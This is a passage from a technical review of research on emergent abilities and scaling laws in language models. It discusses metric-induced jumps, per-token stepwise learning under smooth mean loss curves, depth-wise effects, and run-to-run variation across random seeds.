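Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty using the scores of the same smaller models whose trends they then plotted. This sorting could cause some of the cancellation between the hard and easy groups. Suppose models become more confident as they grow but are still guessing. Questions they happen to guess wrong will land in the hard group, where scores will fall, while lucky guesses will raise scores in the easy group. Ranking difficulty with one set of models and plotting the results of another would reduce the problem,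 provided the two sets did not share the same mistaken guesses.

### Single questions and the state of the debate

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shares all three of the mirage paper's authors. It measured how closely scores on individual questions followed the amount of computation used in training, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share of questions fell to 40% when the score was the probability of the correct answer divided by the total for all the available options. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and accuracy was even less predictable.

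This is because the probabilities of the wrong options change too. If the correct one of four options has a probability of 0.4, the model answers correctly when the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly when one of them has 0.6. These shifts do not cancel out over many questions, because their effect depends on whether a particular wrong option overtakes the right one. This qualifies the earlier advice to use continuous metrics. The Brier score is continuous, but it is hardly more predictable than the normalised probability it is based on. The log-probability of the correct answer is predictable, but it can rise while that of a wrong answer rises faster.

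Later work has not settled the dispute. Berti and colleagues conclude that metrics explain some jumps but not all. They also cite Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones and found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes some jumps to differences between training runs with different random seeds. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

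Some researchers think the debate is about the wrong thing. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that emergence comes from the cooperation of many simple units, and that disputes over metrics miss this. Berti and colleagues favour a similar proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who would call an ability emergent only if a simpler description of the network's internal workings explains it. On this view, neither a smooth curve nor an abrupt one shows whether an ability is emergent. That may be a better definition, but it leaves open whether a particular jump on a plot comes from the model or from the metric.

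### From model size to depth

The mirage argument carries over to layers in one important respect, which is that a score with a threshold can turn a smooth underlying change into a jump across layers as well as across model scales. In the earlier example, the logit gap grew by the same amount at every layer, but the top token flipped at one. The formula p^k would also apply if a researcher used a lens to decode a multi-token answer at each layer and gave credit only when every token was right.

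Layers form a causal sequence, unlike models of different sizes. Layer 17 works on the vector that layer 16 produced, but a 175-billion-parameter model does not work on the output of a 13-billion-parameter one. Because a jump between layers happens within one computation, researchers can investigate it by copying or altering vectors. Models of different sizes are trained separately, so some of a jump between them may come from chance differences in training. Such differences don't arise between points on a prompt's layer curve, because every point comes from the same model and input.

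Depth might also contribute to the emergence of abilities as models get larger. Wei and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a task requires may grow at least in proportion to its number of sequential steps. Du and colleagues' results give little support to this explanation for the four datasets on which their models improved late. Their three models have 24, 28 and 58 layers, yet performance began to improve at about the same training loss in all of them.

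Wei's defence of exact match is also weaker when applied to layers than to model size. A user would receive a small model's wrong answer, but wouldn't see the top token at layer 17 unless the model stopped there. In this respect, the mirage argument applies more strongly to depth than to size.

Model size can also be sampled more finely than depth. Developers can in principle train models at as many intermediate sizes as they can afford, and Wei doesn't expect a real jump between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 parameters. A 32-layer transformer has only 32 layers to compare, and more test data can't show whether a change within one block was gradual. But low probabilities are easier to measure with a lens than with an exact-match test. The lens gives every token's probability directly, so finding that a token has a probability of 1 in 20,000 doesn't require sampling 100,000 answers.

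The mirage argument also covers only one of the two errors that matter for layer curves, since it explains how thresholds can create jumps but not how averaging can hide them. Suppose that a model family gets each digit of a five-digit answer wrong below a certain model size and right from that size on, with a different size for each digit. The token edit distance then falls from 5 to 0 one digit at a time. If the sizes also vary between questions, the average over many questions can fall smoothly even though every digit changed abruptly. The smooth curves for GPT-3 therefore don't establish that the models improved gradually on each digit.

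Sun and Wang's analysis has the same weakness. If each model family improved suddenly but at a different size, a curve fitted to thousands of models could still be gradual. Their statistical model allows for differences between architectures, but an adjustment that only raises or lowers each architecture's curve would not align the sizes at which the curves jump.

Hu and colleagues come closer to ruling out hidden jumps because they also fitted a separate curve to each question. The questions started from different success rates and improved at different speeds, but most followed the power law. A comparable test for layers would plot a continuous metric separately for each token.

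## Smooth training curves made of stepwise learning

Researchers have already made token-by-token comparisons of this kind for training. They save a language model at many checkpoints and record its loss on each token, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that token. Loss is continuous, so a scoring threshold can't explain a sudden drop in it. Mean loss falls smoothly over training, roughly as a power law, but the loss on a single token often falls much more suddenly. These findings concern training rather than depth, and a skill that a model acquires suddenly could still take many layers to carry out.

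### Skills that add up to a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's abilities consist of separate skills, or "quanta". A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it acquires the most useful ones first. Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that the share of tokens depending on the k-th most common skill is

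p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

A token's loss is b until the model has the skill and a afterwards. Once the model has the first n skills, its mean loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) · Σ p_k, with k running over the missing skills.

This sum shrinks roughly as n^(−α). With α = 1, 5.8% of tokens still have a high loss after the model has learned ten skills, and 0.6% after a hundred. The mean loss follows a power law even though each token's loss drops completely in a single step.

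If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). If the number of training steps a skill requires is proportional to 1/p_k, the exponent for training steps is α/(α+1). According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses it to derive how loss depends jointly on model size and the amount of unique data.

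Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the mean loss fell smoothly. This shows that stepwise learning can produce a smooth average curve, but the data was built from separate skills.

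Michaud and colleagues found less clear steps in natural text. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Some tokens improved at one model size, but most improved at several. They suggest that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on several skills. That is hard to test, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

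"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests its theory indirectly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameter changes would improve each prediction. The theory predicts that group sizes follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08, and the measured exponent was about −1.24. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but only weakly tests it.

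### One sigmoid per token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, studied single tokens on a much larger scale. They consider three possible sources of the power law in mean loss:

- It comes from training as a whole, such as the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or noise.
- The loss on each token falls as a power law.
- The model learns different tokens at different times.

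They trained models in over 110 runs, in which they varied the training steps, the amount of data or the model size.

| What varies | Parameters | Training tokens | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | 1.5 billion | 300 billion | 1, plus 2 with other seeds |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1–35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion | 60 |

The largest model was therefore trained on only a thirtieth of the largest dataset. When data or model size varies, the points on a token's curve also come from separately trained models, so a drop may partly reflect differences between training runs.

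To each token's loss they fitted a sigmoid,

ℓ_i(a) ≈ c_i + Δ_i · [1 − σ(λ_i(a − τ_i))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here a is the position on the chosen axis, c_i is the final loss and Δ_i is the size of the drop. The learning time, τ_i, is the centre of the drop, and λ_i is the sharpness of the drop. The fit also allows the loss to rise, as it does when a model forgets.

The rate at which a sigmoid falls is a bell-shaped pulse centred on τ_i. Wang and colleagues shifted all the pulses to a common centre and averaged them into one shared pulse, g. If p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, the mean loss should fall at the rate

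−dL/da ≈ Σ_τ p(τ) · g(a − τ).

This is the smearing formula for layer curves, applied to rates of change. The reconstruction closely matched the measured rate on all three axes. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. Wang and colleagues conclude that the shape of the mean curve comes mainly from when the model learns each token.

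A power law in the mean would not by itself favour this explanation. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the softmax and the standard loss function can produce one on their own. When a model learns distributions that put most of their probability on a few outcomes, its loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires the curves for single tokens.

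### How abrupt are the drops?

The reconstruction works for wide drops as well as abrupt ones, because the smearing formula holds for both and the drops' width has little effect on the mean when learning times are widely spread. It takes its learning times and its pulse from the same curves whose mean it reproduces, so a close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new data. It also worked in models with 19 million parameters, where it explained 95.5–98.8% of the variation in the rate of decline across four combinations of data and tokenizer.

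A sigmoid can also fit a fairly slow decline. Over the middle half of its fall, it differs from a straight line by less than 1% of the total drop. The width of the fitted drops is therefore crucial, but it is hard to interpret because the appendix does not state the unit of the training axis. The median λ is 0.313, so the middle 80% of a typical drop takes 14 units. If the run lasts 1,000 units, that is 1.4% of training, which is abrupt by most standards. If it lasts 100, that is 14%, equivalent to a ramp of four or five layers in a 32-layer network.

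Wang and colleagues give no figures for how well the sigmoid fits individual tokens. The mean of the fitted curves matches the mean loss, but errors in individual fits can cancel out when averaged. They print 50 raw curves with their fits, five from each tenth of the training range. These curves have localized drops at very different times, but the researchers chose examples with a strong signal.

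*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reaches a different conclusion about OLMo-2, an open language model. Losses on individual tokens were often noisy and had no obvious common form, and power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The smooth power law appeared only after averaging over many tokens. Both papers find that averaging hides a lot of variety, but they disagree about the shape of individual tokens' loss curves. Fitting sigmoids and power laws to the same tokens would test this directly, and Wang and colleagues have released loss curves for a million tokens.

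Even a smooth curve for a group of similar tokens may hide abrupt changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits changes in loss into contributions from different directions in the model's parameter space. Groups of tokens with smooth loss curves showed sudden changes along some of these directions. A jump along one direction may not show up in the loss, because changes along other directions can offset it.

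The similarity of the pulses is also weaker evidence than it looks. Aligning noisy curves on their fitted centres can produce a pulse from noise, and any pulse computed from a fitted sigmoid is a symmetrical bell by construction. Wang and colleagues compared the mean pulse for each of seven types of text, including mathematics and code, with the overall mean pulse. Each cosine similarity was at least 0.999, whereas two sigmoid pulses score 0.91 if one is twice as wide as the other. The mean pulse therefore hardly differs between types of text, but the pulses of individual tokens within each type could still vary widely.

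### Repeated runs and interventions

Repeated runs are the best way to check whether a drop in loss is noise, because a chance drop would not recur at the same time under a different random seed. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the loss on a given token fell at a similar time and in a similar way in all three runs. However, these examples were selected, and the paper doesn't report how often runs agree for tokens in general.

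On average, the model learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context before those that required a long one. This order is evidence that the fitted centres are not pure noise, but gradual declines with different starting times would also produce it.

The researchers then trained a small transformer on synthetic data whose difficulty they could control. It learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, each with a one-token answer. The loss on most answers started at about the same high value, as expected from guessing, and fell to nearly zero within a limited stretch of training. The model learned short expressions first. When all lengths were equally common, the mean loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, which supports the claim that the mix of difficulties shapes the mean curve.

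After alignment, one shape captured 86.3% of the energy in the pulses of groups that had different learning times, and two shapes captured 94.8%. These are again averages over groups. The drops are easier to trust here than in natural text because the starting and final losses are known in advance.

Another check compared the order in which two models learned the same 5,955 expressions. One model had trained on equal numbers of expressions of each length, and the other mostly on short ones. The correlation was 0.87, but this is only weak evidence that they learned individual expressions in the same order. If both models learned ten equal groups in the same order, but the expressions within each group in random order, the correlation would be 0.99.

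Changing the training data gives stronger evidence about timing. Wang and colleagues resumed training from three checkpoints and gave extra weight to expressions with particular learning times. Expressions with learning times near the checkpoint helped most, while those with much earlier or later times helped little. With well-targeted weighting, the model reached a given loss 2.3 times as fast from step 100,000 and 5.6 times as fast from step 300,000. The drops came earlier but were not consistently steeper.

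The gain was smaller on natural text. The researchers resumed training a 290-million-parameter model at step 2,000, favouring text samples in which many tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The model reached the same validation loss about 11% faster. A second method, which kept adjusting the sample weights during training, was 1.12 times as fast as ordinary training. Learning times are therefore useful for choosing data, but samples whose loss is about to fall a lot are worth favouring even if it falls gradually. The second method, for instance, predicts each sample's progress with a power law, which has no abrupt drops.

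### Training runs that split into two groups

Averaging over training runs can mislead in the same way as averaging over tokens. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small transformers on addition with 200 random seeds at each model size, and on counting with 250, then tested them on longer problems than those in the training data. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, successes and failures, so the mean accuracy may describe hardly any actual run. In the addition task, mean accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size because the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The clusters also appeared in the loss on each answer's worst token, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

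In the counting task, mean accuracy fell and then rose as models became wider, but the successful runs improved throughout. The dip came entirely from a change in how many runs succeeded.

Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started from a trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output matrix with random values, using 80 different seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The resulting models formed two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Loss was also split (p < 0.001). The division therefore mainly reflects whether a model had relearned the answer format, more than what it knew. With the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, all runs scored around 25% or higher.

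A mean score can hide differences between models, as a grammar experiment shows. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. On sentences where the rules differ, most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. If 70% of the six-layer models had learned the correct rule and the rest the wrong one, the mean would be about 70% at both depths, even though no six-layer model would score 70%.

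Seeds also affect when a model acquires a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Some of the smaller models never learned one task, completing a repeated string, and the rest learned it at widely different points in training. In the plotted run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Late in training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump is abrupt even though probability is a continuous metric.

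Changes in attention patterns are a likely cause of the jumps. Copying the patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after a jump into the one before it recovered most of the improvement. The jumps came at different times for different prompts from the same task, so the researchers analysed each prompt separately.

Learning times varied much more between seeds in these runs than in the examples from Wang and colleagues. Model size may be part of the reason. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned earlier and more reliably, and the model that Wang and colleagues trained with three seeds had 1.5 billion parameters. The choice of tokens may also matter. Comparing learning times across seeds for a random sample of tokens, at several model sizes, would show how much of the difference comes from each.
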